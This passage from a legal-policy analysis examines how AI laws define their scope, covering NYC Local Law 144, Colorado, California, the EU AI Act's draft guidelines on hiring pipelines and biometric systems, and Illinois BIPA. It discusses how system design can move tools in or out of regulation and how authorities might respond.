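The law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making". According to Consumer Reports' *New Research*, the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection interpreted this to mean tools whose output is the only factor in the decision, the most important of several factors, or a reason to override other conclusions, including a person's. PYMNTS's *Cornell University Finds Few Companies Disclosing AI Influence on Hiring* reports that an earlier proposal would have covered most such tools.

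Suppose an employer gives the software's score 30% of the weight and two recruiters' ratings 35% each. The tool is formally outside the law, although its score can still decide who gets the job when the recruiters disagree. Under the department's wording, it also matters which decision is under review. If the software discards 900 of 1,000 applications and recruiters interview the rest, people make the final choice, but the software alone rejected the 900. A rule that covers only the final choice would miss this arrangement. Local Law 144 covers screening, but the employer decides for itself whether the law applies to its tool.

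Few audits have appeared. Two months after enforcement began, Fleischer-Black, in *NYC AI Audit Law*, found public results from only five companies. For *Null Compliance* (2024), a study led by Cornell University, student investigators searched for the required documents at 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 and notices to candidates from 13. Gerchick and colleagues (2025) looked for every public audit up to early November 2024 and found 44 reports covering 116 audits. These included audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, which they contrast with an industry report that more than 98% of those companies use hiring software. The 98% figure probably includes programs that only store applications.

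In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published a review of the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller judged enforcement "ineffective", citing poor handling of complaints and inaccurate compliance reviews. The Comptroller's staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 instances of potential non-compliance, while the city had found one, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). Bryq's *NYC Local Law 144*, a vendor's guide, says the department identified no violations, perhaps because a potential breach does not count as a violation. The city had particular trouble where employers disclosed nothing, according to the Comptroller's press release, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025).

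### Colorado and California

Colorado's 2024 AI Act would have regulated "high-risk" systems, but it never took effect. On 14 May 2026 Governor Jared Polis signed the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, which replaced it with rules on automated decision-making technology. The new law takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by the AI company xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). The law covers technology used to "materially influence a consequential decision" in fields such as education and employment, and it protects job applicants as well as customers.

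Colorado's threshold is much lower than New York's. Under the definition that Mayer Brown (2026) summarises, a tool's output must be more than a minimal factor and must affect the outcome, for example by ranking, scoring or recommending. The law excludes incidental, trivial and clerical uses. It would probably cover the software with 30% of the weight, which New York's law excludes.

Colorado's Department of Law published interim draft rules on 6 October 2026, including a presumption of material influence. Such a presumption usually means that the company must show that its tool did not matter. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the US Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, Crenshaw (2026) asked the department to narrow the presumption to match the statute and to give companies at least twelve months to comply.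 The draft kept the January start date, but the department said it would focus on "egregious and intentional violations". Crenshaw objected that this statement does not bind future enforcement, and expected the final rules only shortly before the law starts.

California's rules on automated decisions start on the same day (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*), but they apply only to businesses covered by the state's privacy law and exclude systems whose outputs receive meaningful human review. Colorado's law has no such exclusion, according to the law firm ZwillGen. ZwillGen suggests that a company might still argue that its tool has no material influence if a reviewer examines every output alongside the relevant inputs and exercises independent judgement. The result would depend on what the reviewer actually does.

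### Redesigning the decision

The same change to a hiring process can therefore remove a tool from the scope of one law but not another. The table starts from a tool that ranks job applicants and assumes that each law applies to the company.

| Change | EU AI Act, under the draft guidelines | New York City | Colorado | California |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A recruiter clicks "approve" on each ranking | Still high-risk | Still covered, because the ranking is the main factor | Still covered | Probably still covered, because the review is not meaningful |
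| A recruiter reads every application and gives the ranking less weight than their own rating | Still high-risk | Not covered | Probably covered, unless the ranking makes no difference | Probably not covered |
| The tool only files applications by vacancy | Exempt, but the provider must register it | Not covered | Probably not covered, as a clerical use | Probably not covered |

Careful human review is the hardest change to judge. Applicants benefit when a recruiter reads every application, and a lawmaker might welcome this. But a biased ranking can still affect close decisions, and in New York nobody would have to audit it.

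Employers can also easily claim careful review without providing it. A recruiter who has to check 500 rankings in an eight-hour day has less than a minute for each. The employer can still describe this as independent judgement, and a regulator would need working records to show otherwise. A drafter who wants to exempt reviewed decisions could require employers to record how long reviews take and how often reviewers disagree with the ranking, though reviewers might rarely disagree because the tool is good.

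Employers can also describe their use of a tool too narrowly. A company might say that its software only organises applications, while its recruiters open them in the order the software suggests and stop when they have enough candidates. New York's law depends on actual use, so the company's description should not matter, but the employer both describes the use and decides whether the law covers it. PYMNTS reports that some employers say their tools fall outside the definition, but does not establish whether they are right.

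### What missing audits say about motive

Employers may have published no audit for different reasons. Some may never have used such a tool. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* reports that others stopped using them because of the law. Some may use a tool in a minor role that the law does not cover, and some may be breaking the law. Only employers that changed a tool's role to escape the audit, while relying on it much as before, would be avoiding the law through system design.

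*Null Compliance* takes its title from this problem. Employers have so much discretion over whether they are covered that a missing audit proves neither that an employer broke the law nor that it avoided coverage. The Comptroller's 17 cases are better evidence of possible breaches that the city missed, but they do not show that any employer redesigned its hiring process. Weak enforcement may even make redesign less likely, since an employer that expects no inspection can ignore the law without penalty.

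To establish motive, an investigator would need records from before and after July 2023 showing how much weight the employer gave the software's score, who changed that weight and why. A change made that summer could be innocent if the employer had begun to distrust the score. Lawyers' advice would often be the most revealing evidence, but it is usually confidential.

The EU's registration duty should provide some of the evidence that New York lacks, because a provider that claims an Article 6(3) exemption must give its reasons in a written assessment. Researchers will be able to count the registered systems, and authorities can ask for the assessments. But a provider that removes mentions of hiring from its materials and concludes that its product has no listed use does not have to register, because it is not claiming an exemption.

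## Deciding what counts as one system

The hiring assistant in the previous section was one product from one company, but hiring software is often a chain of programs, in which one reads the CVs, another compares them with the vacancy and a third shows the results to a recruiter. A company that cannot change what its software is for may still be able to divide it so that no part has a purpose on the EU AI Act's list of high-risk uses. Even a rule with a well-chosen trigger then covers none of the parts, unless it also specifies which parts an authority should judge together.

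Suppose a vendor replaces the "fit" score in its product with three modules. One sorts each applicant's degree into a standard category, one counts years of experience, and one checks a professional licence against an official register. In its draft guidelines of May 2026, the European Commission accepts that sorting degrees may be a preparatory task and checking a licence a narrow procedural one. Article 6(3) exempts both kinds of task. Counting years is probably similar. Although each module produces only facts, the recruiter still gets a ranked list, because an ordinary sorting formula puts the licensed applicants with a relevant degree and the longest experience at the top.

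### The rule on split architectures

Paragraph 75 of the draft deals with such designs, which the European Commission calls split architectures. If several AI systems form part of a more complex one, and their combined purpose or joint outputs "materially influence an individual decision", the Commission treats them as a single AI system. The three modules and the formula would therefore probably count as one high-risk system. The modules would also lose their exemptions, because an exemption no longer applies if the whole system influences key aspects of the decision. The same rule covers AI agents (programs that carry out linked steps with little supervision) if those steps together serve a high-risk purpose.

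Under paragraph 76, however, a procedural or preparatory function connected to a high-risk system can stay exempt if it is "genuinely separable" from that system and does not structure or feed outputs that materially influence the examination of an individual case. In hiring, for example, the Commission exempts an interview-scheduling tool that matches calendars, sends reminders and records requests for a sign-language interpreter, because nothing it does affects who gets the job.

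Paragraph 90 applies the rule to the exemptions but is broader for agents. Read literally, it denies an exemption to any system that is part of a complex interconnected system, such as an agentic one, whether or not the combined system influences a decision. The scheduling tool would then become high-risk once its vendor connected it to an agent that ranks applicants, although it would still only match calendars. The paragraph cites paragraph 72, which covers a different subject, so the Commission probably meant to restate paragraph 75. Unless the final version corrects this, vendors of agents will have to guess which reading applies.

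A program can influence the outcome without being part of the employer's system. The Commission leaves out a tool that helps an applicant tailor a CV to a vacancy because the applicant starts and controls it outside the recruitment process, even though the tool may change who gets an interview.

### A hiring pipeline, part by part

Now suppose an employer receives 1,000 applications and processes them with a four-part product from one vendor.

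| Part | Judged alone | Judged within the pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Text extraction turns each CV into fields such as employer and dates | Exempt, as a narrow procedural task | Probably part of the high-risk system, because the score depends on the fields |
| Duplicate removal deletes repeated applications | Probably exempt if it deletes only exact copies | Unclear |
| A model scores each applicant's fit for the job | High-risk | High-risk |
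| A ranked display lists applicants by score | Probably not an AI system, because it only sorts numbers | Part of the high-risk system, because it determines whom the recruiter sees first |

The fit score would be high-risk even if the vendor sold it alone, so the open issue is how much of the pipeline the requirements cover. If the text-extraction software misreads a two-column CV and drops a five-year job, the applicant gets a low score even though the scoring model works as designed. Tests of the scoring model alone would not reveal the error. Yet the European Commission exempts very similar software when it only organises CVs in a database for recruiters to search, rather than preparing them for scoring.

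Duplicate removal is harder to classify. Recital 53 of the Act lists duplicate detection as a procedural task, and the Commission exempts software that marks exact duplicates in visa files, provided it does not filter out or hide documents. Deleting an identical copy changes nobody's score, but software that also looks for near-duplicates might discard an applicant's corrected CV, or one of two applicants with the same name. Both kinds of software pass the remaining files to the scoring model. Paragraph 76 does not define "feed", so a broad reading would bring both into the high-risk system, while a narrower one would include only the kind that can lose an applicant.

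### The same pipeline from two vendors

Suppose instead that one company sells the text extraction and duplicate removal, another sells the score and the display, and the employer connects them. The second company still sells a high-risk system. The first company's position is unclear. Customers also use its software to read invoices, so it is separable in the ordinary sense, but it fails the other condition in paragraph 76 because it feeds the score.

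That matters only if the extraction software has a listed use, because a system without one needs no exemption. If the company advertises a connection to the scoring product, the software's intended purpose probably includes hiring. If the company advertises the software for "any document" and excludes no uses, the European Commission's rule on broad descriptions could also bring hiring into the software's purpose. The company would then need an exemption that depends on what its customers attach to the software, although it must classify the software before selling it. An authority would probably not pursue a maker of document readers on this basis, but the draft's wording would allow it.

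The pipeline with no fit score creates a bigger gap when two vendors supply it. Suppose one sells the modules that report degrees, experience and licences, the other sells a dashboard that sorts by any column, and the employer writes the sorting formula. Neither vendor sells a ranking. Paragraph 75 would probably make the combination one high-risk system, but none of the three paragraphs on combined systems identifies its provider. The employer is the most likely provider because it assembled the system for its own use, but it may be a small firm that cannot inspect the modules.

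The case against the vendors would be stronger if they had a common owner, or if they published a template with the formula already filled in, because their own materials would then show a joint purpose. Without such evidence, an authority could not easily tell a plan to split a product from the ordinary practice of buying software from several suppliers.

### Software layers and foreign processing

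Yew and colleagues describe other hypothetical ways to arrange a system so that the AI seems to fall outside the Act. One is to put ordinary software on top of a model, since Recital 12 of the Act excludes systems that run on rules "defined solely by natural persons". For example, a vendor could have a model score every CV overnight and store the results, so that recruiters open only a plain sorting program. Yew and colleagues call this "reverse AI-washing", after the practice of marketing ordinary software as AI. The tactic should fail in this case, because the model still evaluates applicants and is high-risk on its own. The sorting program is also part of the system under Sun and colleagues' definition.

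A vendor would have a better argument if it trained a model on past hiring decisions, derived a ten-line points formula from it, deleted the model and then sold the formula. The formula infers nothing when a recruiter runs it. The word "solely" counts against the vendor, because a model produced the rules, but the vendor could reply that its staff reviewed and adopted each one. Applicants would face much the same bias either way. Yew and colleagues want EU lawmakers to clarify that layers of software do not take a system outside the Act. To cover this case, the clarification would have to mention formulas derived from models.

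A company could also try to avoid the Act by processing data abroad and sending only a final result to the EU. The Act covers providers and users in other countries if people use the system's output in the EU. In Yew and colleagues' example, several models outside the EU label a video's speech, images and sound, a rule-based program there merges these into a single label, and only that label reaches EU users. The company could argue that the label is the rule-based program's output, not the AI's. A company could similarly place a person abroad between the AI's recommendation and the EU customer.

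An employer in Berlin would gain little by only moving its servers abroad, because the Act covers users established in the EU wherever the software runs. To try to avoid the Act, it would have to buy a shortlist from a foreign agency that runs the software itself. Recital 22, which is meant to prevent circumvention, describes almost this arrangement, in which an EU company contracts work out to a company abroad that uses a high-risk system and sends back the output. The agency's best remaining argument would be that its own staff read the applications and chose the shortlist. If they just forwarded the software's ranking, the employer would still be using the AI's output.

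When Google was sued under an Illinois biometric privacy law, it argued that the law did not reach conduct in the cloud and on remote servers. The court refused to dismiss the case, emphasizing that Illinois residents had taken the photographs and uploaded them from an Illinois internet address. The decision has no authority in the EU, but it is an example of a court considering where the affected people were.

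### Specialised products with a general label

Yew and colleagues also expect some providers to present a high-risk system as a general-purpose model, because the Act imposes fewer duties even for models with systemic risk than for high-risk systems. In their example, a company that sells AI to schools describes it as a general model with education as one of many uses. They suggest this may already be happening, citing AI companies that describe their technology as general while offering it for education. This evidence does not show that the companies chose the description to avoid the Act, and a chatbot that students use for every subject may well be general.

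The Commission's rule on broad descriptions, published a year after their paper, would make the label much less useful, because a product offered for every use would normally count as offered for marking exams too. In its commentary *European Commission publishes long-awaited guidelines on high-risk AI systems* (2026), the law firm Hogan Lovells calls this "a very significant expansion" that could subject both makers and business users of chatbots to the high-risk requirements.

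A provider could respond by selling a model without an interface, which is not an AI system. Schools could not use it until another company built a product around it, and that company would become the provider of the high-risk system. The model's maker would keep only its duties as a model provider. This division of work is reasonable if the second company is independent and understands how the product marks students. It looks more like avoidance if the model's maker supplies a nearly finished marking tool and leaves a small reseller to add a login page.

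### How provider duties change hands

Providers have most of the duties for high-risk systems. Deployers, the organisations that use the systems, have fewer. Article 25 transfers the provider's duties to a deployer or another company in three situations, which the European Commission lists in its draft:

- The company puts its name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market, although a contract may allocate the duties differently.
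- It makes a "substantial modification" to a high-risk system, which remains high-risk.
- It changes the intended purpose of another system, such as a general chatbot, so that the system becomes high-risk.

According to the European Commission's *Article 25* page, the original provider stops being the provider of that particular system but must give the new provider information and reasonable technical access. This duty does not apply if the original provider clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. A vendor that rules out hiring uses in all its materials can therefore keep its product out of the high-risk category and owe no documentation to an employer who ignores the exclusion.

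Yew and colleagues expect providers to describe their systems' intended uses narrowly for this kind of reason. Companies have already argued over their roles under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, which puts heavier duties on the "controller" of personal data than on a company that processes it for the controller. Microsoft argued that it wasn't responsible for telling students about their data because their school was the controller.

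Deployers have the opposite incentive, to avoid making a substantial modification. Suppose an employer buys a high-risk CV ranker and wants it to favour applicants who resemble its best salespeople. It could fine-tune the model by training it further on the records of 500 past hires, or it could write an instruction that describes the qualities it wants and gives five examples. Yew and colleagues suggest that a company might choose the instruction even if both methods had the same effect, because it could then argue that it had not really changed the system.

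The argument is weaker than it looks, because the Act's definition of a substantial change does not mention fine-tuning or prompting. Under Article 3, a change is substantial if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the original conformity assessment (the check on whether a system meets the requirements) and it either affects compliance or alters the assessed purpose. An instruction to prefer graduates of five universities could make the ranker discriminate and so count as substantial, while fine-tuning that the vendor had planned and assessed might not.

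Prompting may still help a company in a dispute because it can leave less evidence. Fine-tuning leaves a training set and a new file of parameters, while a recruiter can change a prompt in a minute and keep no copy. The ranker's instructions for use probably also tell customers to write prompts, which supports a claim that the vendor foresaw them. Companies also have innocent reasons to prefer prompting, since it is cheaper, needs few examples and is easy to undo. An authority would learn more by comparing the rankings before and after the change than by asking which method the employer used.

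Article 25 has no numerical test for a substantial modification, unlike the Commission's one-third rule for modified general-purpose models, which is based on training compute. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), by the Brussels think tank CERRE, stresses that AI systems change frequently. According to CERRE, the EU's AI Office was still developing guidelines on substantial modification and on responsibilities along the chain of suppliers in June 2026.

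### Applying the two tests consistently

An authority applying paragraphs 75 and 76 has to decide whether a combination "materially influences" a decision and whether a part is "genuinely separable". The European Commission words the first test differently elsewhere in the draft, where it is enough that software "appreciably influences" the decision-making process in hiring, or that a targeted job advertisement "meaningfully conditions" access to work. Recital 53 words it differently again, exempting systems that have no impact on the substance, and thereby the outcome, of a decision. These may all be the same standard, but a provider whose software has a small effect could reasonably read "appreciably" as stricter than "materially".

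A regulator has good reasons to keep a flexible test instead of setting a numerical threshold. If a score counted only when it carried more than half the weight in a decision, vendors would sell scores that carried 49%. A flexible test lets an authority look at what happens to applicants, and the draft's examples show where the Commission would draw the line in common cases. Hogan Lovells expects the rule to discourage providers from designing systems to exclude components that contribute to a high-risk function.

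Providers must apply the same words before a sale, often without seeing the rest of the customer's software. Osborne Clarke warns in *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026) that the exemptions could be narrower than many providers anticipate. Secure Privacy expects authorities to start from the guidelines, although they are non-binding, so a provider that disagrees will need to document its reasons carefully. Some companies would prefer a higher threshold. Workday, which sells hiring software, has proposed policies that would cover AI only when it is a "controlling" factor in a decision. Yew and colleagues note that this could let Workday argue that collecting signals from several AI tools falls outside the rules.

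Tests could settle part of the disagreement. An authority could run the same 1,000 applications through the pipeline with and without one part and count how many names change on a shortlist of 20. Taking out the step that deletes exact duplicates might change none, while replacing the fit score with a random order would change nearly all. But the result depends on the comparison, which the draft does not specify. Without text extraction, the pipeline produces no shortlist, so that part's influence looks total. If the authority instead replaces it with a rival's extraction software, perhaps one name changes, and its influence looks trivial. Comparing a part with a reasonable substitute seems fairer, because it measures what the vendor's own choices contribute.

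"Genuinely separable" is a less useful test, because developers build most modern software from parts that can run alone, and a vendor can put any of them in a separate contract. If separability were enough, every split architecture would pass. The other condition in paragraph 76, whether the part feeds an output that influences the decision, is more useful. A drafter could keep only that condition and state that a supplier has no provider duties if it neither knew nor could reasonably have known how its customers would combine its product with others. This exemption would protect the maker of the document reader, but not the two vendors who publish a ready-made formula.

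## Classifying biometric systems

Biometric systems analyse faces, voices and other bodily traits. While disputes about hiring software are mostly about how much a program influences a decision, disputes about biometric systems are about what data the system uses, what it compares the data with, and whether the person takes part. The EU AI Act's definitions cover all three, along with the system's purpose. US lawmakers have mostly named a kind of data, such as a scan of the face, or a technique, such as facial recognition, so a US developer can sometimes escape a rule by changing how its software works.

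The AI Act's list of high-risk uses has three biometric entries: remote identification, sorting people by sensitive characteristics such as ethnic origin, and emotion recognition. All three involve "biometric data", which the Act defines as personal data resulting from technical processing of someone's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics. This includes data about gait, voice, typing rhythm and heartbeat as well as faces and fingerprints. EU data protection law counts such data as biometric only if they also allow or confirm a person's unique identification. The AI Act omits this condition because, according to the European Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026, the Act is meant to cover systems that use a face or voice for other purposes too.

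### Remote identification

Article 3(41) sets three conditions for a remote biometric identification system: the system's purpose is to identify people, it does so without their active involvement, and it compares their biometric data with a reference database. A vendor can take its product out of the category by designing it so that any one of these conditions is not met, as examples from the Commission's draft show.

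| Condition | Covered | Not covered |
|---|---|---|
| Identification is the purpose | A border gate compares a traveller's face with the passport photograph and with a criminal database | The gate compares the face only with the passport photograph |
| No active involvement | Surveillance cameras on the walls or ceiling of a metro station identify passengers | Passengers step up to a sensor that serves as their ticket |
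| Comparison with a reference database | Software compares a fugitive's stored gait profile with camera footage | Software follows a suspect across cameras by clothing colour and body outline |

The border gate shows the difference between identification and verification. Verification only confirms that a person is who they claim to be, by comparing a live face or fingerprint with a record the person holds, for example on a passport chip or phone. The record can also sit in a central database, but only if it is encrypted and the individual holds the key. Once the gate also searches a criminal database, verification is no longer its sole purpose, although the traveller notices no difference. A vendor might try to sell the passport check and the criminal search as separate products, but the draft's rule on split architectures would probably treat them as one system.

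Active involvement is harder to judge. People must take part consciously, for instance by presenting themselves to a sensor the operator has installed for that purpose, and telling them about the cameras is not enough. According to the European Commission, police who photograph a suspect in custody and search a database with the photograph are not using a remote system, whereas police who use body cameras to film a demonstration of hundreds of people meet the condition of remoteness.

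Two of the draft's examples are difficult to reconcile. The traveller at the border gate deliberately faces the camera, yet the extra database search makes the system remote. In the other example, an authority fences off part of a city square for a major event and checks everyone who enters against a watchlist of terrorism suspects. The European Commission does not consider this system remote, because notices announce the checks and visitors must stand in a marked zone and face the sensor. Perhaps the difference is that the visitors know about the checks, while the traveller believes that the gate only reads the passport. If so, a border authority could take its gate out of the remote category by putting up a sign. The gate would probably still be high-risk under a separate entry for identifying people in border control, but that entry would not cover a concert hall that did the same.

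Suppose a football club has banned 300 people and expects 40,000 visitors. If ceiling cameras search the crowd for the banned fans, the club is using a high-risk system. If the club moves the cameras to the turnstiles and makes each visitor step in front of one, the software compares the same faces with the same records, but the system is no longer high-risk. Visitors benefit from the change because they know when they are scanned and the club cannot follow them around the ground afterwards. However, the software may be just as likely to mistake an innocent visitor for a banned one, and inaccurate and biased results are among the Commission's reasons for putting remote identification on the high-risk list.

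The draft also leaves out a "smart corridor" that photographs people from several angles as they walk into a venue and compares them with a database of registered visitors. Registered visitors take part because they signed up, but the software must also scan unregistered people to find out that they aren't in the database. The European Commission does not explain why unregistered people count as active participants.

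Shrinking the reference database does not keep a system from being classified as biometric identification, because one person's data, even a single picture of a suspect, can be enough. A collection of templates made from pictures on the internet also counts as a reference database. A system can avoid this classification, however, if it compares faces only with one another. For example, investigators may use software to group all appearances of a face in crime scene footage without matching them to an outside database. The European Commission treats this as a step before identification, provided that all the material has a direct link to the crime scene.

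A vendor could try to stretch that example by grouping every face that passed through a shopping district in a week. Its software would output "person 412" and a list of places, and an officer who recognised the face would supply the name. The vendor could argue that it had no reference database. An authority could reply that a week of stored face templates is such a database, since searching them for a particular person is much like searching an index of pictures from the internet. The authority would have the better argument, partly because the footage would not be linked to a particular crime scene.

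The classification of appearance-based tracking depends on which traits the software uses and how it uses them. Following a red scarf uses no biometric data. Searching footage for a thin woman of about 160 centimetres with dark hair and brown eyes is biometric categorisation, because the software sorts people by bodily traits without establishing who they are. Categorisation is high-risk only if the system infers sensitive characteristics, which do not include age and gender. If software combines face, height, build, hair and gait to single out one individual, and matches the combination with a stored record, the European Commission calls it identification. A vendor that keeps adding traits to a clothing search will eventually reach the regulated category, but the draft does not specify how many traits are needed.

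### Live and later identification

The Act's ban on real-time remote identification for law enforcement in public places has exceptions for finding missing people and victims of certain crimes, preventing imminent threats to life and terrorist attacks, and locating or identifying suspects of listed serious crimes. The Act classifies the same software as high-risk but allows it when police run it on recorded video, so vendors and police have a strong reason to add a delay.

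Article 3 defines identification as real-time if capture, comparison and identification all happen without a "significant delay", and it expressly includes limited short delays. Recital 17 adds that minor delays must not be used to get around the rules, but neither text sets a limit in minutes. The recital associates real-time identification with live or near-live material, and later identification with material recorded before the system was used on the people concerned.

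A camera system that stores each minute of video and then searches it for wanted people is still a real-time system. A search of last month's footage is clearly retrospective. An hourly search of railway station footage falls in between, because the video is already recorded but some of the people in it may still be on the platform. A sensible test would be whether police could still act on a match while the person was nearby, because that is what makes live identification different for the person in the street. A fixed time limit would be easier to apply but, like a fixed weight for hiring scores, also easier to design around.

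The Act also bars police from using later identification in an untargeted way, without a link to a particular crime, threat or missing person. The European Commission's example is police running facial recognition on everyone filmed in a city centre over a weekend to detect possible offenders. Nobody may rely solely on the system's output to make a decision that has adverse legal effects on a person, and police must record each use.

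Police searching for a suspect as part of an investigation also need authorisation from a court or an administrative authority whose decisions are binding, and they must request it no later than 48 hours after they start. Initial identification is exempt. The European Commission treats a search as initial identification when police want to know who someone is, as when detectives compare a burglar's face from a security camera with police files, and as a targeted search when they want to know where a suspect is. An airport's first search of its cameras for a wanted person also counts as initial identification, but once the system has found a match, further searches for the same suspect do not.

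These limits remove much, but not all, of the benefit of a delay. An hourly search for anyone of interest would be untargeted and therefore illegal, even if it counted as later identification. An hourly search for twenty named suspects could be lawful with an authorisation, which may cover a specific group. The suspects would not have to be wanted for one of the serious crimes that justify live use. Recital 95 provides that the conditions for later identification should not become a way around the ban, and a court would probably rely on it against a police force that ran such searches all day.

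The difference is larger for now because the rules take effect at different times. The ban on live identification has applied since February 2025, but the conditions on later identification are among the high-risk duties that the Digital Omnibus postponed to December 2027. Until then, a police system that identifies people after a delay long enough to count as significant avoids the ban and has almost no duties under the AI Act, although data protection law still applies.

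### Emotion in voices and in text

An emotion recognition system infers people's emotions or intentions from their biometric data. The Act bans such systems in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons, and treats them as high-risk elsewhere. These rules apply whether or not the system also identifies the person.

Software that infers emotion from the rhythm of someone's typing is therefore covered, but software that infers it from the text they typed is not. The European Commission treats even stylometry, the analysis of writing style, as text-based and so not covered. It also counts an angry "attitude" as an emotion, so a vendor cannot avoid the definition by using that word. Fatigue and pain are physical states, so a camera that detects a sleepy driver is outside the category. So is software that counts how often a newsreader smiles, unless it uses the smiles to infer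 how the newsreader feels.

Suppose a call centre wants to know which customers are angry. A program that measures the pitch and volume of their voices is high-risk, and the draft lists it as an example. If the vendor instead converts each call to text, deletes the recording and runs a sentiment program on the transcript, the system is probably not high-risk, though the draft does not discuss this design. A plain transcript records what the customer said but not how the voice sounded, and the sentiment program receives the same kind of input as one that analyses emails.

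An authority could object that the transcript results from technical processing of a voice, which comes close to the Act's definition of biometric data. It could add that the transcriber and the sentiment program together take in a voice and output an emotion, and the rule on split architectures supports treating them as one system. But the authority would still have to show that this system infers the emotion from a characteristic of the customer's body or behaviour, and the draft's examples suggest that words alone do not count as such a characteristic.

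The design works only if the transcript records nothing about the voice. Many transcription programs can mark pauses, laughter or shouting. The draft treats a raised voice as a readily apparent expression, which does not count as emotion recognition in itself but becomes part of it when software uses it to infer anger. A transcript that includes "[shouting]" would therefore bring the system back into the category. The vendor would find it harder to defend a single model that takes in audio and produces both the transcript and an emotion score, because it would be hard to show that the score came only from the words.

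An authority could test this by having an actor read the same fifty sentences calmly and then angrily. If the transcripts match but the emotion scores differ, the system is using the voice. A system that passes would give customers some protection, since people control their words better than their tone, but the call centre would still get a list of angry customers. Customers would also lose some protection, because the system would probably take a sarcastic "thank you very much" literally.

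The vendor has more at stake if it analyses the employees who answer the calls, because scoring their tone of voice would normally break the workplace ban. Scoring transcripts of what they said would probably avoid the ban, but the software might still be high-risk as a tool for monitoring workers' performance.

### Face geometry in Illinois

Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA) requires private companies to inform people in writing and get their written authorisation before obtaining their biometric identifiers or biometric information. People can sue over violations. The law defines a biometric identifier as a retina or iris scan, a fingerprint, a voiceprint, or a scan of hand or face geometry, and it excludes photographs. Biometric information is information derived from an identifier and used to identify an individual.

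The statute does not define "scan of face geometry." The phrase fits software that measures distances between features, such as the eyes and the nose. Most current face-matching engines compare numbers that do not have to correspond to particular measurements. A company could therefore argue that it scans faces without recording their geometry.

Clayton Zellmer, who never used Facebook, sued the company after friends uploaded photographs of him. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, decided *Zellmer v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* in 2024. The case concerned Tag Suggestions, a feature that proposed names for people in users' photographs. Facebook's software found and cropped each face, centred and scaled it, and turned it into a string of numbers that the company called a face signature. The software compared the signature with stored templates of the uploader's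 friends who had switched on face recognition, then deleted the signature whether or not it had found a match.

The trial judge had ruled for Facebook because it could not possibly get consent from every stranger in a photograph. The Ninth Circuit rejected that reasoning and held that BIPA protects people who have no relationship with the company. Facebook still won because the court held that an identifier must be able to identify someone. The judges relied on the ordinary meaning of "identifier" and on the statute's list of identifiers, each of which is unique to a person. BIPA therefore does not cover a scan of face geometry that cannot identify anybody.

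Zellmer pointed out that a signature could predict age and gender and that the software recorded where in the photograph a face appeared. The court answered that knowing a person's gender narrows the possibilities only to about half the population, and noted that Facebook's software had wrongly matched Zellmer to a woman. It accepted a product manager's statement that nobody could reconstruct a face from the numbers or use them to identify non-users.

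This part of the ruling is open to criticism. Face recognition does not require anyone to work backwards from the numbers, because it compares one string of numbers with another. If Zellmer had joined Facebook and switched on the feature, the company could have matched a signature made in the same way with his template. The signature failed to identify him at least partly because Facebook's database had no template to compare it with.

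The ruling does not protect every company that describes its data as numbers. The Ninth Circuit endorsed an earlier decision about Apple's photo app, under which BIPA applies if a company could identify someone from a face scan, even if it chooses not to. A vendor that sends strings of numbers to customers who hold names and matching templates would probably still be covered. The winning company's system kept no templates of strangers, compared faces only with a limited group of users who had opted in, and deleted the signatures immediately. This protects strangers better than storing their faces would, so it is not a clear case of avoidance.

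The EU would probably classify the feature differently, as high-risk, even though Facebook deleted each signature within a fraction of a second. The feature's purpose was to identify people in photographs, those people did nothing to take part, and the friends' templates formed a reference database.

The decision's influence is uncertain. Goldman (2024), in *Facebook Defeats BIPA Face-Scanning Lawsuit*, notes that the Ninth Circuit is not normally the leading authority on an Illinois statute. He expects far fewer successful claims if other courts follow the decision, but if they do not, the Illinois Supreme Court may have to settle the question. The judges also limited their conclusion to the evidence before them and did not decide whether creating a signature and deleting it almost immediately counts as collecting it.

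Illinois has since changed the penalties for violations but not the definition. ID Tech Wire's *Meta Prevails in BIPA Lawsuit Over Face Tagging* reports that an amendment to count penalties per person instead of per scan became law in August 2024.

### Tracking without faces

Restrictions on US police use of biometric systems usually name a specific technique. Four states and at least 19 cities in other states bar their police from using facial recognition to identify or track people live, according to industry figures in The Washington Post's *Police secretly monitored New Orleans with facial recognition cameras* (2025). Such a rule does not restrict the equipment itself. Dallas police have bought cameras that come with facial recognition but say they do not plan to use it (Wood, 2026, *Dallas police expand AI camera presence, say they won't use facial recognition*). Under the EU Act, the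 maker of such cameras could be selling a high-risk system even if the police never switched the function on.

Veritone, a US video analytics company, chose a different technique. Its product Track searches video for people by body size, gender, hair colour and style, clothing and accessories, and assembles sightings from different cameras into a timeline, according to MIT Technology Review's *How a new type of AI is helping police skirt facial recognition* (2025). Police can add footage from body cameras, drones, YouTube and residents' doorbells. Federal prosecutors began using Track in August 2024, and by May 2025 it had 400 customers, including police departments and universities. Track then worked only on recorded video, but Veritone's chief executive, Ryan Steelberg, said a live version was less than a year away.

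Track does not supply a name, and it may lose someone who changes clothes. But a detective who follows a backpack to a shop where its owner paid by card can get the name from the bank. Nathan Wessler, a lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which campaigns against such surveillance, argues that someone who wears the same boots, coat and backpack all winter has the same profile every day. He argues that following that person through many recordings would be roughly equivalent to face recognition. His colleague Jay Stanley called Track the first product he had seen that made it feasible to track particular people broadly and at scale.

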